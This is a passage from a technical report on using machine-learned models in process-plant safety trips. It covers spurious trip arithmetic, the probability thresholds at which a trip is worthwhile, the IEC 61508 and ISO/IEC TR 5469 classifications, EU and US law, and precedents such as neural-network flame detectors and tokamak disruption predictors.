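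These ratios are hard to apply to a single restart. CCPS also states that most incidents happen during start-up, although start-ups take up only a small part of a plant's life. If incidents were five times as frequent per hour during start-up, start-ups would have to take up more than a sixth of the plant's time to account for most incidents. Either the ratio isn't hourly or it is too low. The figures also include start-ups after long maintenance, as at Texas City, and these differ from a restart a few hours after a false trip.

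There are still good reasons to expect trouble after a false trip. *Process Upsets Require Focus* (2024), a bulletin for plant staff from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, warns that an emergency shutdown can leave valves in different positions than a normal shutdown would. The control room fills with extra people, and pressure to resume production encourages the crew to repeat whatever worked last time. An abandoned start-up can also leave material where it doesn't belong. At a plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia, in 2001, a failed start-up sent an unusually large amount of partly reacted plastic into a waste tank. The plastic foamed and blocked the vent, and pressure built up. When workers tried to open the tank about twelve hours after the start-up attempt, the cover blew off and killed three of them.

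A plant can include the risk of a restart accident in the cost of a false trip. If one restart in 10,000 led to a $500 million accident, the risk would add $50,000 to the cost of each false trip.

### Spurious trip rates and two-out-of-three voting

In the teaching slides *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the spurious trip rate as the sum of three contributions: devices acting without cause, devices tripping when they detect a dangerous fault in themselves, and false demands, such as sunlight that a flame detector mistakes for a fire. A learned model's false positives belong with the false demands, since the hardware is working correctly and the interpretation is wrong.

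For the devices themselves, let λ_SO be the rate at which one channel acts without cause, β the fraction of those failures that channels share, and MTTR the mean time to repair. If detected faults only raise an alarm, the rates are:

1oo1: λ_SO

1oo2: (2 − β)λ_SO

2oo3: 6[(1 − β)λ_SO]² × MTTR + βλ_SO

With 1oo2, either channel can trip the plant alone, so the rate nearly doubles. It falls slightly short of double because a fault shared by both channels causes only one trip. With 2oo3, any of the three channels may fail first, and either of the other two must then fail before a technician repairs the first, which gives the factor of six. This term is usually tiny, so nearly all spurious 2oo3 trips come from shared faults.

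Suppose that each of the vessel's transmitters gives false high readings at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, that β is 5% and that repairs take 24 hours. The table shows the results for false trips next to the PFDavg values already calculated for missed trips.

| Voting of the transmitters | Spurious trips a year | PFDavg | Dangerous faults tolerated | False high readings tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
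| 1oo1 | 0.0088 | 0.00131 | 0 | 0 |
| 1oo2 | 0.017 | 0.000068 | 1 | 0 |
| 2oo3 | 0.00044 | 0.000072 | 1 | 1 |

A KooN group tolerates N − K dangerous faults and K − 1 false signals. The smallest group that tolerates one of each is 2oo3, which is why it is so common. Compared with 1oo2, it protects almost as well against missed trips and has about one fortieth as many spurious trips, but it needs one more transmitter. *Spurious activation and operational integrity evaluation of redundant safety instrumented systems* (Qi, Kan and colleagues, 2020) gives formulas for any other KooN arrangement.

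The value of β needs care because, as Lundteigen and Rausand point out, the shared causes of spurious failures may differ from those of dangerous ones. A stuck actuator, for example, can stop a valve from closing but can't make it close early.

Voting among transmitters does not make the shutdown valve more reliable. Adding a second valve in series makes missed trips rarer, but it nearly doubles spurious closures because either valve can close by itself. Voting among three identical copies of a learned model would produce false trips about as often as using one copy.

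### The probability at which a trip is worthwhile

Suppose that a model reports a probability p that the current readings come from a real demand. Let C be the cost of a needless trip and L the loss that a needed trip prevents, after subtracting the cost of the trip itself. If the plant trips, it wastes C with probability 1 − p. If it keeps running, it loses L with probability p. Tripping has the lower expected cost when

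(1 − p)C < pL

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

With C at $1 million and L at $500 million, the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2%, so the inlet should close even when the model estimates only a 1% chance that something is wrong.

Many classifiers return the more probable answer, which means they use a threshold of 50%. That is right only if the two errors cost the same. If the probability of a real demand on the vessel were 40%, such a classifier would not shut it down, and the plant would face an expected loss of $200 million to avoid an expected cost of $0.6 million. An assessor should therefore ask which threshold the developers chose and why.

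| Case | C | L | Trip when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vessel as assumed | $1 million | $500 million | 0.2% |
| A loss as large as Texas City's | $1 million | $1,500 million | 0.07% |
| A much more expensive shutdown | $50 million | $500 million | 9.1% |
| Relief valve works nine times in ten | $1 million | $50 million | 2.0% |
| Conventional trip stays in service | $1 million | $2.45 million | 29% |

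The last two rows differ because L covers only the loss that other layers would not prevent. If the 47-bar trip remains in place, it misses 0.0049 of demands, so the expected loss when an additional model does not trigger a shutdown is only $2.45 million. Even the 29% threshold is too low if the model closes the same shutdown valve as the trip, because the model cannot help when that valve sticks.

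The formula assumes a single choice between tripping now and never tripping, but the model decides again a minute later. A short wait adds little risk at 41 bar and a great deal at 49. The formula also depends on accurate probabilities. A model that reports 0.1% when the true figure is 1% will fail to trip when it should, and real demands are so rare that operators are unlikely to notice the error.

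### Why most of the model's trips would be false

Real demands are so rare that even a very accurate model would mostly trip for nothing. A model that makes one decision a minute makes 525,600 a year. If it wrongly signals a demand once in a million decisions, it causes about 0.53 false trips a year. The outlet blocks 0.1 times a year. Even if the model catches every blockage, the false share of its trips is

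0.53 / (0.53 + 0.1) = 84%

This counts every blockage as a real demand, including those the operator would have dealt with after the alarm. If only the remaining 0.01 blockages a year count, the false share is 98%.

An 84% false share might still be acceptable if the model were the vessel's only protection. Each trip would have a 16% chance of being real, which is eighty times the 0.2% threshold. But the vessel already has an alarm and a conventional trip, and with both working as calculated, the expected loss from leaks is

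0.1 × 0.1 × 0.0049 × $500 million = $24,500 a year

An extra model could save at most this amount, but its false trips would cost about $530,000 a year. Even a model that caught every blockage would need a false positive rate of no more than one in 21 million decisions to break even.

These calculations assume errors in successive minutes are independent. On a real plant, the pressure at 10:01 is almost the same as at 10:00, so a model that is wrong once will probably be wrong again a minute later. Suppose engineers run the model on recorded data and find that its false positives come in runs of ten minutes. One decision in a million is still wrong, but each run would cause only one false trip, because the first error would stop the plant. The vessel would then have 0.053 false trips a year instead of 0.53, and the share of trips that are false would fall to 34%.

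Correlated errors can also make things worse. If a drifting transmitter caused the false trip, it may well cause another after the restart. Errors tend to cluster in unusual conditions. If all the false positives occurred during 100 hours of start-up each year, the error rate in those hours would be about one in 11,000 decisions, when another shutdown and restart would be least welcome.

The chance of a missed trip also depends on whether the model's errors are independent. The pressure takes three and a half minutes to rise from 40 to 47 bar, which gives the model three chances to recognise the blockage. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of failing, all three would fail in about one in a thousand blockages. If the same misleading pattern persisted throughout, the figure would be closer to one in ten.

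A common remedy for false trips is to require two positive results in a row. This would almost eliminate them if errors were independent, but it removes far fewer when errors are correlated. It also delays the shutdown by a minute, during which the pressure rises by 2 bar.

Delays work better when the disturbance is brief. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, describes a high-temperature trip on a steam system at a British refinery. Engineers simulated the process and found that a time-delayed trip with two set points would let the control system correct the milder failures without weakening the protection. A plant that wants fewer needless shutdowns should probably try this kind of redesign before considering a learned model.

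### How false trips lead to bypassed protection

With 0.53 false trips and 0.1 real ones a year, the crew would see about five false trips for each real one. An operator who dismissed every trip as false would usually be right and might work for years before being wrong. The Petro Solutions' engineering explainer *What is the Spurious Trip?* describes how operators then lose trust in the function and bypass it, sometimes permanently.

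After a false trip, a technician may reasonably bypass the function to look for the fault without stopping the plant again. Once production resumes and the fault doesn't reappear, nobody is eager to restore a function that may cause another shutdown. CSB's digest warns against bypassing critical safety devices while troubleshooting during start-ups and shutdowns, when the temptation is greatest.

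Even a short bypass matters because the function fails on every demand while it is inhibited. If the vessel's trip were out of service for 1% of the year (less than four days), its PFDavg would rise from 0.0049 to about 0.015, which is three times the target and only SIL 1. Without equivalent temporary protection, the trip can be bypassed for less than an hour a year before its PFDavg exceeds the target.

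Investigations of both 2005 accidents found crews working around their equipment, although neither accident began with a bypass after false trips. At Texas City, the procedure called for a level reading of 50%. Operators routinely filled the tower higher because a falling level might have cut the flow to the furnace and tripped it, stopping the start-up. Filling the tower higher to avoid this trip helped create a hazard that no other trip covered.

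At Buncefield, the gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and they didn't always record the fault. They also brought in a small alarm clock, partly to remind them when tanks were nearly full. The operations manager did not know how often the gauge failed. Staff at a plant with an unreliable model could improvise in similar ways, so an assessor should treat the model's false trip rate as a safety figure as well as a commercial one.

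### Should one money scale cover lives?

The threshold C/(C + L) requires a price for everything in L, including deaths. One objection is that no amount of lost production can justify a death. Another is that the company pays for a needless shutdown, while workers and neighbours suffer much of the harm from a missed one. The formula also gives people beside a more profitable unit less protection from the same hazard, because the threshold rises with the cost of a shutdown. If C rises from $1 million to $50 million and L stays the same, the threshold rises from 0.2% to 9.1%.

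Tolerable-risk criteria settle much of this trade-off by setting the limit on missed trips before anyone considers the cost of false ones. The vessel's target came from the tolerated frequency of leaks, without regard to the cost of a shutdown. *High/low demand* (Lundteigen and Kvam, 2025) likewise sets a limit for a function with two demands a year without putting a price on shutdowns.

Cost then matters only when choosing among designs that meet the limit. It is a good reason to prefer 2oo3 transmitters to 1oo2, but it does not justify raising a model's threshold so far that the function misses more than 0.005 of demands. Lundteigen calls functional safety risk-informed rather than purely risk-based, because regulations and industry practice also constrain the decision.

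A fixed limit still involves a trade-off between money and lives. Whoever decided to tolerate a leak once in 20,000 years, rather than once in 200,000, accepted some risk of death in return for a cheaper plant. But people can see the limit and argue about it in advance. It applies equally to profitable and unprofitable units, and an operator cannot relax it on a day when stopping would be expensive.

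Tolerable-risk criteria can also rule out a model that trips too often. Suppose one restart in 10,000 caused an accident as serious as the flange leak. At 0.53 false trips a year, the restarts would cause 0.000053 such accidents a year, more than the 0.00005 the plant tolerates for the leak itself. If the plant applied the same limit to restart accidents, it would have to reject the model even if lost production cost nothing.

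## Checking what the standards and the law allow

Even if a learned model met the vessel's reliability target and rarely tripped by mistake, an assessor might have no basis for approving it. Engineering standards are mostly voluntary, but regulators use them to judge whether a plant has followed good practice. The law binds the plant directly, although legislators wrote most of it without learned models in mind.

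### Artificial intelligence in IEC 61508:2010

A learned trip will normally fall under IEC 61508-3, so that standard is the first to check. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and covers artificial intelligence in one table row in part 3 and one short entry in part 7, a catalogue of techniques.

The table grades software architecture techniques by SIL. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, says the standard recommends against AI at SIL 2, 3 and 4 and is neutral at SIL 1. The vessel's trip is SIL 2, so the recommendation against AI applies.

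A developer may still use a technique graded "not recommended", but has to justify it during safety planning and get the assessor's agreement. In principle, then, a SIL 2 trip could use a learned model if the assessor accepts the justification.

The row's full title is "artificial intelligence – fault correction", which is narrower than AI in general. The matching entry in part 7, clause C.3.9, describes software that forecasts faults and corrects them while the system runs. Its drafters probably had rule-based expert systems in mind, because the entry says engineers can derive the rules from the specification and check them against it, which nobody can do with a neural network. The entry is also surprisingly favourable to AI. Analog Devices quotes its statement that AI can support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way in diverse channels of a system", and takes this as a hint that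 the guidance may loosen.

Published readings of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 differ on how far it rules out AI. *Incorporating artificial intelligence (AI) in Safety-critical systems*, a project description from the Norwegian university NTNU, states that IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 "explicitly exclude the use of AI". *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) makes the slightly weaker claim that IEC 61508 in practice forbids AI in many critical infrastructures. Analog Devices reports only the grades the standard assigns.

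NTNU's reading is too strong for IEC 61508, since a developer can use a "not recommended" technique if the assessor agrees. NTNU also cites no clause of either standard. The claim about practice is closer to what a developer will experience, because most of part 3 assumes that people wrote the code from a specification, so a developer with a trained network has to find substitutes for many of its steps.

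A developer could also argue that the row does not apply to a trip classifier, because the classifier corrects no faults. That may well be right, but it would help the developer little, because the classifier would still have to meet the rest of part 3, which does not mention AI.

### Usage levels and technology classes in ISO/IEC TR 5469

In 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). A technical report gives information and sets no requirements, so a supplier's claim to "comply with TR 5469" means very little. The report notes that mature safety standards do not yet cover AI and that some forbid it, but it doesn't name the ones that do.

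TR 5469 sorts proposals by what the AI is used for and by how far engineers can show that it is safe. The hydrogen-dispersion study cites the usage scale, which runs from A1 to D. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make the function's decision automatically | A model that votes on the trip |
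| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decision | A model that looks for drift in the safety transmitter |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that derives a trip rule from plant data |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decision | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model that changes how often the trip is needed |
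| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A sales forecast on a separate network |

Classifying a model as A1 or A2 needs care, because TR 5469 warns that the assessment of a diagnostic model may change with the importance of the diagnosis. If the safety controller ignores a transmitter whenever the model flags drift, the model can block a trip, however it is classified.

The second scale has three technology classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review with existing safety standards. For class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For class III, neither the standards nor any known additional methods are enough.

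The class depends on what the developers can demonstrate, so two neural networks may fall into different classes. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the demonstration is easier where a known scientific relationship links the inputs to the output. The vessel's pressure, inlet flow and outlet position obey a simple mass balance, so engineers can check a small classifier's answers against physics, but they have no comparable equation for deciding whether a patch of pixels shows a flame.

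One component can also contain elements of different classes. The software libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic may be class I, while the trained network that runs on them is class II or III. A supplier who has developed the libraries to IEC 61508 therefore still has to deal with the trained network, which is the harder part.

TR 5469 joins the two scales in a table, which it presents as an example:

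| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Existing safety standards | Existing standards plus requirements suited to the level | No adequate methods known at publication |
| D | Existing safety standards | Existing safety standards | Existing safety standards |

For class II, the developers choose the additional requirements by working through three stages: acquiring data, training the model, and producing outputs in service. Each stage needs its own acceptance criteria. For the vessel, these might cover how many start-up blockages the data include, the model's errors on data kept out of training, and whether the inlet shuts within 30 seconds.

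A footnote restricts models at levels A1 to C to learning during development, and only a model at level D may keep learning in service. The introduction to TR 5469 gives the two familiar objections to continued learning: it undermines earlier tests, and it favours common data over rare emergencies.

The class III column records what experts knew in 2024, and language models have become far more capable since. But greater capability alone does not move a model out of class III, because there is no accepted way to show that the model has the properties a safety function needs, and a higher score on a general test doesn't provide one.

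### Four proposals on that scale

| Proposal | Usage level | Likely class | What TR 5469 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen flame classifier that can trigger a shutdown | A1 | II | Existing standards plus additional requirements |
| Learned vote on the vessel's trip | A1, or arguably C if it only adds trips and has no credit | II | Existing standards plus additional requirements |
| Model that tunes normal control | C | I or II | A route for a frozen model only |
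| Language-model agent that can command a trip | A1 | III | No adequate methods |

The flame classifier is at A1 even if a conventional controller counts the votes of several detectors, because the classifier still decides automatically whether its own detector reports a fire. Class II is a reasonable starting point for a frozen model if the developers can define the flames it must recognise and the backgrounds it must ignore, such as sunlight and hot exhaust. If they can't, they have little to test against, and class III is more accurate.

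A learned vote that can veto the vessel's trip is clearly at Level A1. An uncredited model that can only add trips is harder to classify. Level C includes AI that clearly provides extra risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to acceptable risk. The vessel's designers could argue that such a model fits Level C if it had its own solenoid valve and the conventional trip stayed as it was. That argument fails for a reactor that must not stop halfway, and for the vessel once the plant claims credit for the model.

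The control-tuning model fits level C rather than D, even though it runs in the BPCS and has no connection to the SIS, because TR 5469's example for level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. If poor tuning doubled the number of blocked outlets, the vessel's existing loop would no longer be reliable enough. A controller that retunes itself by learning from live data would also break the offline-learning limit, even if it never operated the shutdown valve.

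This will matter more as such models spread. In *State of the art for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2024), a report for the Norwegian petroleum sector, DNV expects AI to enter control functions, including well control, in the longer term. It expects autonomous systems to appear first where they can do little damage, such as in underwater vehicles.

Removing the language-model agent's write access does not necessarily make it acceptable. If operators act on its advice, the agent is at level C, where the table has no route for class III either. A strict assessor would accept it only at level D, where nothing it displays could influence a trip or a bypass. This restriction is severe for an advisory tool, and a developer might reply that the table is only an example. The developer would still have to propose a method of assessment, which TR 5469 does not provide for class III.

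### The third edition and the specification it depends on

IEC is close to replacing the 2010 edition. Voting on the final text of part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, and the other parts are at the same stage (IEC, 2026). National committees can now only approve or reject the text, so any further changes should be editorial. IEC's records don't yet give a result. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Until then the 2010 edition remains current.

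The new edition adopts the three software technology classes (I, II and III), which Part 4 defines in relation to AI (IEC, 2026). It is less certain which of them the standard covers, because the drafts differed on this.

According to BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the British consultation page for the 2025 draft of part 1, the draft applies to class I software, and to class II software in combination with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, but not to class III software. According to a note, SILs can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise SIL 3 hardware for a language model, and a buyer could easily assume the SIL also covers the model.

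The draft scope of part 3, in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, is garbled. It applies part 3 to class I, then lists classes II and III after a semicolon without any condition. That could mean that part 3 covers all three classes, or that an editor dropped a few words excluding some of them. The draft also places the definitions one clause earlier than part 1 does, which suggests that nobody had yet reconciled the two parts. Part 1's version makes more sense, since a standard can hardly set software requirements for a class defined by the absence of adequate methods.

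IEC's summary of the final part 1 mentions a clarification of the scope on AI but doesn't give the wording. According to the summary, the related requirements are limited to hazard and risk analysis and references to external guidance. The only clauses it names concern human factors and security. Most of the practical rules on AI will therefore probably be outside IEC 61508.

IEC (2026) lists no change to part 3 that mentions AI, but new requirements for offline support tools may cover the software that trains the model for a learned trip. The final text also moves the guidance on "data driven systems" to its own annex. In IEC 61508 this phrase refers to conventional software that engineers configure with tables of data, so the annex is not guidance on machine learning. IEC (2026) does not list the old entry on AI and fault correction among the main changes to part 7, so that entry may remain.

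Class II therefore depends on TS 22440. Part 1 covers requirements for AI inside a safety function, for conventional functions that protect against an AI system, and for AI used in development, according to DIN's German project page, *Artificial intelligence*. Part 2 gives guidance and part 3 gives examples. BSI says the series applies to all types of AI, with specific detail on machine learning.

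The TS 22440 series has moved slowly. ISO/IEC registered the projects for parts 1 and 2 on 6 May 2024, and part 3 was still a committee draft when IEC closed its comment period on 10 April 2026. If the new edition of IEC 61508 is published before TS 22440 is complete, it will refer developers of class II models to unfinished rules.

IEC 61511, the standard that plant owners follow, is further behind. The set of its documents that IEC (2026) issued in February still contains the 2016 edition with its 2017 amendment. A revision is under way, according to VDE DKE's *Funktionale Sicherheit* (2025), a German conference programme. For a project starting now, the most practical course is to work to the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, use TR 5469 to structure the safety argument, and get the assessor's written agreement to this approach before collecting data.

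### What a certificate covers

A supplier may offer a learned detector or logic module with a SIL certificate, as some makers of flame detectors already do. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) explains that companies call components developed to the standard "compliant items", and that testing organisations such as Germany's TÜVs often assess them. This assessment is commonly called certification.

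The certificate covers only the component, but a safety integrity level (SIL) requirement applies to the whole function. Slides from ISA SafeSec (2024), an industry event, assign the requirement to the safety instrumented function as a whole, and the draft third edition rules out a final SIL statement for part of a safety function.

Suppose that the vessel's owner replaced the safety controller with a certified learned module whose PFDavg is 0.0002, comfortably within SIL 3. With the same transmitter and valve, the loop would come to

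0.00131 + 0.0002 + 0.00350 = 0.00501

which is just over the target of 0.005. The loop would miss the target even though the new part is two levels better than SIL 1 and the function needs only SIL 2. The sum also assumes that 0.0002 includes the model's wrong decisions. Many certificates give only the failure rate of the electronics.

An assessor should therefore find out whether the certificate covers the trained model or just the hardware and libraries, and which version of the model the certifier examined. The safety manual should state the conditions under which the claims hold. If the certifier worked to the 2010 edition at SIL 2 or above and treated the AI row as relevant, there should also be a written justification for using a technique that the standard does not recommend.

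The plant remains responsible for the installed function. IEC 61511 allows a plant to select a device because its maker developed it to IEC 61508, or because the device has a good record in similar use. Either way, the plant must show that the device suits the installed function. The certifier has not seen the vessel's hazard study, and a model trained on dry gas may perform badly on gas that carries liquid.

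Suppliers can also be held responsible. The five companies convicted after Buncefield included the maker of the high-level switch and the firm that installed it. For products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, a new EU product liability directive expressly treats software as a product, although it compensates injured people and does not compensate a plant for lost production.

Gofore also points out that IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive. Following a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption that a product meets the matching EU requirements, but an IEC 61508 certificate does not, so compliance with EU law has to be shown separately.

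### The EU AI Act and its list of critical infrastructure

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In a project description written when the Act was still a proposal, NTNU expected safety instrumented systems to fall into that group. The final Act is narrower, and a learned trip can become high-risk only through the uses listed in Annex III or the product laws in Annex I.

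Annex III of the EU AI Act covers safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A learned trip fits that definition, so Annex III covers it if the plant serves one of those uses.

Annex III of the AI Act does not list oil refineries or chemical works. This is easy to miss because the Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from the EU's directive on critical entities, which does include oil refining. The gas plant in the worked example is a harder case. Its trip may well count as part of the supply of gas, which is listed, if the plant feeds a public network, but probably not if it only prepares feedstock for a neighbouring chemical works. A refinery that sells heat or electricity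 to a town may also have only part of its site on the list.

Under Annex I, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the listed laws and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. One of these laws is the Pressure Equipment Directive, whose definition of safety accessories includes devices that shut equipment down when pressure passes a limit. A supplier who sells a vessel with a learned pressure trip as its safety accessory could therefore be selling a high-risk AI system, even if the buyer is a refinery. It is less clear whether the same applies when a plant adds its own trip on site to a vessel that already has a relief valve, because the directive does not cover assembly on site under the user's responsibility.

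A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. A system already in service before the relevant new date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A plant that expects to retrain its model may not be able to rely on this exemption.

High-risk status gives the provider duties on risk management, training data, documentation, accuracy and cyber-security. For critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. A plant that develops a model and puts it into service under its own name is the provider, so it has these duties as well as those of a user.

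*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, discusses the Act's requirements for event logs, human oversight and monitoring after deployment. The oversight article requires that a person be able to interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt. *ARC-2* separates withdrawing an AI's authority from physically stopping the machine, and a plant needs the same separation. When an operator switches off a model that has a veto, the decision should return to the 47-bar limit. Switching off the model should not shut the inlet needlessly or leave the valve unable to act without the model's vote.

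### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It covers machines with moving parts, such as compressors and pumps, and the safety components sold for them. A learned trip that stops the compressor upstream of the vessel could come under the regulation, although the vessel itself is not a machine and a whole process plant usually isn't one.

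An outside body must assess safety components that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A compressor trip that learns in service clearly meets this description. A frozen classifier may not, since its behaviour stops evolving when training ends, but a cautious authority could read the phrase as covering any learned behaviour. A supplier should settle early with the assessment body whether its product needs outside assessment on this ground.

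It may also affect the product's status under the AI Act, because mandatory outside assessment is one of the conditions of the Annex I route. During negotiations on the 2026 amendment, lawmakers debated how far the Act should apply directly to machinery. Compressor suppliers should check the consolidated text of both laws.

### Major-hazard law in the EU, Britain and the United States

For refineries and chemical works, older laws on major accidents matter more than the AI Act. They apply according to the quantity of dangerous substances on a site, whatever technology controls the plant. They neither ban safety shutdowns triggered by a learned model nor provide a special route for approving them.

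In the EU, the Seveso III Directive requires operators to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents, and to be able to prove this to the authority at any time. Operators of sites with larger quantities of dangerous substances must also submit a safety report that demonstrates adequate safety and reliability in design, operation and maintenance. They must review the report before any modification that could significantly affect major-accident hazards. Giving a model a veto over a high-pressure trip would very likely count as such a modification.

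Britain applies similar duties through the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH). It has no equivalent of the AI Act, so HSE deals with AI under existing safety law. HSE treats IEC 61511 as relevant good practice. An operator may depart from it but must then show that the alternative controls the risk at least as well. This is a problem for a learned trip at SIL 2, because the methods for demonstrating its reliability are missing. Under COMAH, the competent authority must prohibit operation if the measures against major accidents are seriously deficient.

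In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the process safety management standard. The standard covers many processes with more than 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas, and requires employers to document that their equipment follows "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". OSHA accepts the American version of IEC 61511 as an example of such practice but does not require it. The Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program sets largely similar duties to protect people outside the plant.

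The American rules on change are a particular obstacle to a model that can alter trip limits. Except for a like-for-like replacement, the employer must follow a written procedure before changing equipment, technology or operating procedures. The procedure has to address the technical basis of the change, its effect on safety and who authorises it. A technician would have to follow it to lower the vessel's limit from 47 to 46 bar. A model that changed the limit by itself would bypass the procedure, unless the plant had already analysed and authorised the full range of limits the model could set.

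## Comparing the proposal with learned models that already trigger protective action

There is no settled route in the standards or the law for approving a safety trip that uses a learned model, so a developer will probably point to precedents. Plants have been able to buy flame detectors that contain a neural network since 2006, and physicists have let learned models trigger emergency gas valves on experimental fusion machines. Learned models also move valves in normal process control, but there they have no authority over the trips.

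### A neural network in a flame detector

General Monitors, an American manufacturer now owned by MSA, launched the FL4000 flame detector in 2006 for refineries, pipelines and offshore platforms. Arc welding, hot pipes and reflected sunlight could set off older detectors and cause unnecessary emergency shutdowns. General Monitors (2006) presented the FL4000's neural network as a way to prevent these shutdowns.

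The detector measures infrared radiation in four bands. *Flame detection system*, a patent for a detector of this type, explains that one band is not enough because hot carbon dioxide in a flame radiates strongly near 4.3 micrometres, but so do other hot objects. A sensor at 2.2 micrometres responds less to flames, so it helps identify the background. The processor extracts the frequencies in each signal, and a small network with four to eight hidden neurons sorts the result into quiet, flame or false alarm.

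Engineers train the network on an ordinary computer with 30-second recordings of test fires and nuisance sources, then load the same weights into every detector of that model. According to the patent, training on a butane lighter, a propane torch and a heptane fire was enough for the network to recognise methane, petrol and all other flames. This is plausible for fuels that contain carbon, since they all produce carbon dioxide when burned. Hydrogen flames produce none, so a refinery with a hydrogen unit would need separate evidence that the detector recognises them. MSA's *Operating Manual FL5000 Multi-Spectrum Flame Detector* (2024), for the successor model, lists test fires for 22 fuels and materials, but not for hydrogen.

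The patent describes network weights that stay fixed after manufacture, although it also mentions a master controller that can load new ones over the data cable. The sales literature could lead a buyer to think that the network learns in service, which is acceptable under ISO/IEC TR 5469 only where the AI cannot affect safety. General Monitors' *FL4000H Multi-Spectral Infrared Flame Detector*, a brochure for a later version of the detector, describes the network's ability to adapt to a customer's conditions as "almost limitless". Baliga and Antabian, both MSA managers, write in *Neural nets improve flame detection* that the breakthrough is the detectors' ability to learn. An assessor should ask which weights are in the unit and who can replace them.

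### What the detector's SIL 3 rating covers

FM Approvals' *Certificate of Compliance to IEC 61508* (2024) declares the FL4000H fit for use up to SIL 3 and gives it a probability of failure on demand of 0.000024. The figure assumes a proof test every 90 days (2,160 hours) and a four-hour repair. Using the certificate's rates for undetected and detected dangerous failures, anyone can reproduce it:

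1.28 × 10⁻⁸ × 2,160 / 2 + 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 4 = 0.0000238

These two terms make up the whole figure, so it excludes the chance that working electronics classify a fire as sunlight. General Monitors' *Safety Manual FL4000H and FL4000 Multi-Spectral Infrared Flame Detectors* (2009) confirms this reading by describing the reliability assessment as a "failure rate prediction" at an average temperature of 40°C.

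The certificate also lists part 3 of IEC 61508, so FM assessed the software against the standard's development requirements. But it does not mention the neural network or its training data. The rating therefore covers hardware failures and the development process, and includes no figure for the classifier's errors. FM's underlying 2009 project report may contain more about the network, and a buyer should ask for it.

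The omission matters because a small error rate would make up most of the total. If the network missed one fire in a thousand, the total would be 0.001024, more than forty times the certified figure and just outside the SIL 3 band.

Separate approvals cover whether the detector recognises fires. Process Worldwide's *Flame Detection for the Oil Industry* reports that the FL4000H passed EN 54-10, a European performance standard for flame detectors. MSA reports that the FL5000, on high sensitivity, responded to a heptane fire about 30 cm square at 95 metres in an average of 14 seconds. It reports a response to the same fire at 24 metres with arc welding three metres from the detector, and at only 9 metres with flickering reflected sunlight.

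These results are more useful to a designer than the SIL because they show where to put the detectors and which nuisance sources to keep away from them. They still don't give the probability of missing a fire. Neither approval accounts for time when the device isn't monitoring for fire. The FL5000 cannot detect a fire while its Bluetooth link is active, and by default the link comes on at every power-up and stays on for up to three minutes if nobody connects.

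The detector outputs an electrical current, normally about 4 milliamps when it detects no fire and 20 when it detects one. An internal fault produces a current below both levels, so the signal for a fault differs from the signal for a fire. The plant's fire and gas controller receives this signal and determines what to shut down, often after a second detector also signals a fire. The network is therefore part of an input element, and the logic solver remains conventional.

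Still, the network has some power to withhold a shutdown, because it can classify strong radiation as harmless. A simple detector would raise an alarm whenever the radiation exceeded a limit. *Infrared Flame Detection System Using Multiple Neural Networks* describes a design that makes these classifications easier to examine, with a separate network to distinguish flames from each type of nuisance source. A tester could then check each network against the source it is meant to reject, such as welding or sunlight.

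### Disruption predictors on fusion machines

A tokamak is a fusion machine that holds a ring of extremely hot gas, or plasma, in a magnetic field. In a disruption the plasma collapses within milliseconds, and the heat and magnetic forces can damage the machine. An emergency valve can reduce the damage by injecting gas, which makes the plasma radiate its energy away. Physicists turned to learned models because theory does not predict disruptions reliably enough, as Vega, Murari and colleagues (2022) explain in *Disruption prediction with artificial intelligence techniques in tokamak plasmas*.

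| Machine and model | Disruptions detected | False alarms in normal discharges | Warning time | Link to the gas valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JET (Britain), APODIS | Over 98% | Under 2% | Hundreds of milliseconds on average | Conventional signals triggered the valve in 67 reported cases |
| EAST (China), random forest | 92%, offline | 9.9%, offline | Up to a second in real-time tests | The model triggered it in dedicated experiments |
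| EXL-50U (China), neural network | 82.4%, online | 16.5%, online | At least 15 milliseconds | Engineers tested the valve separately |

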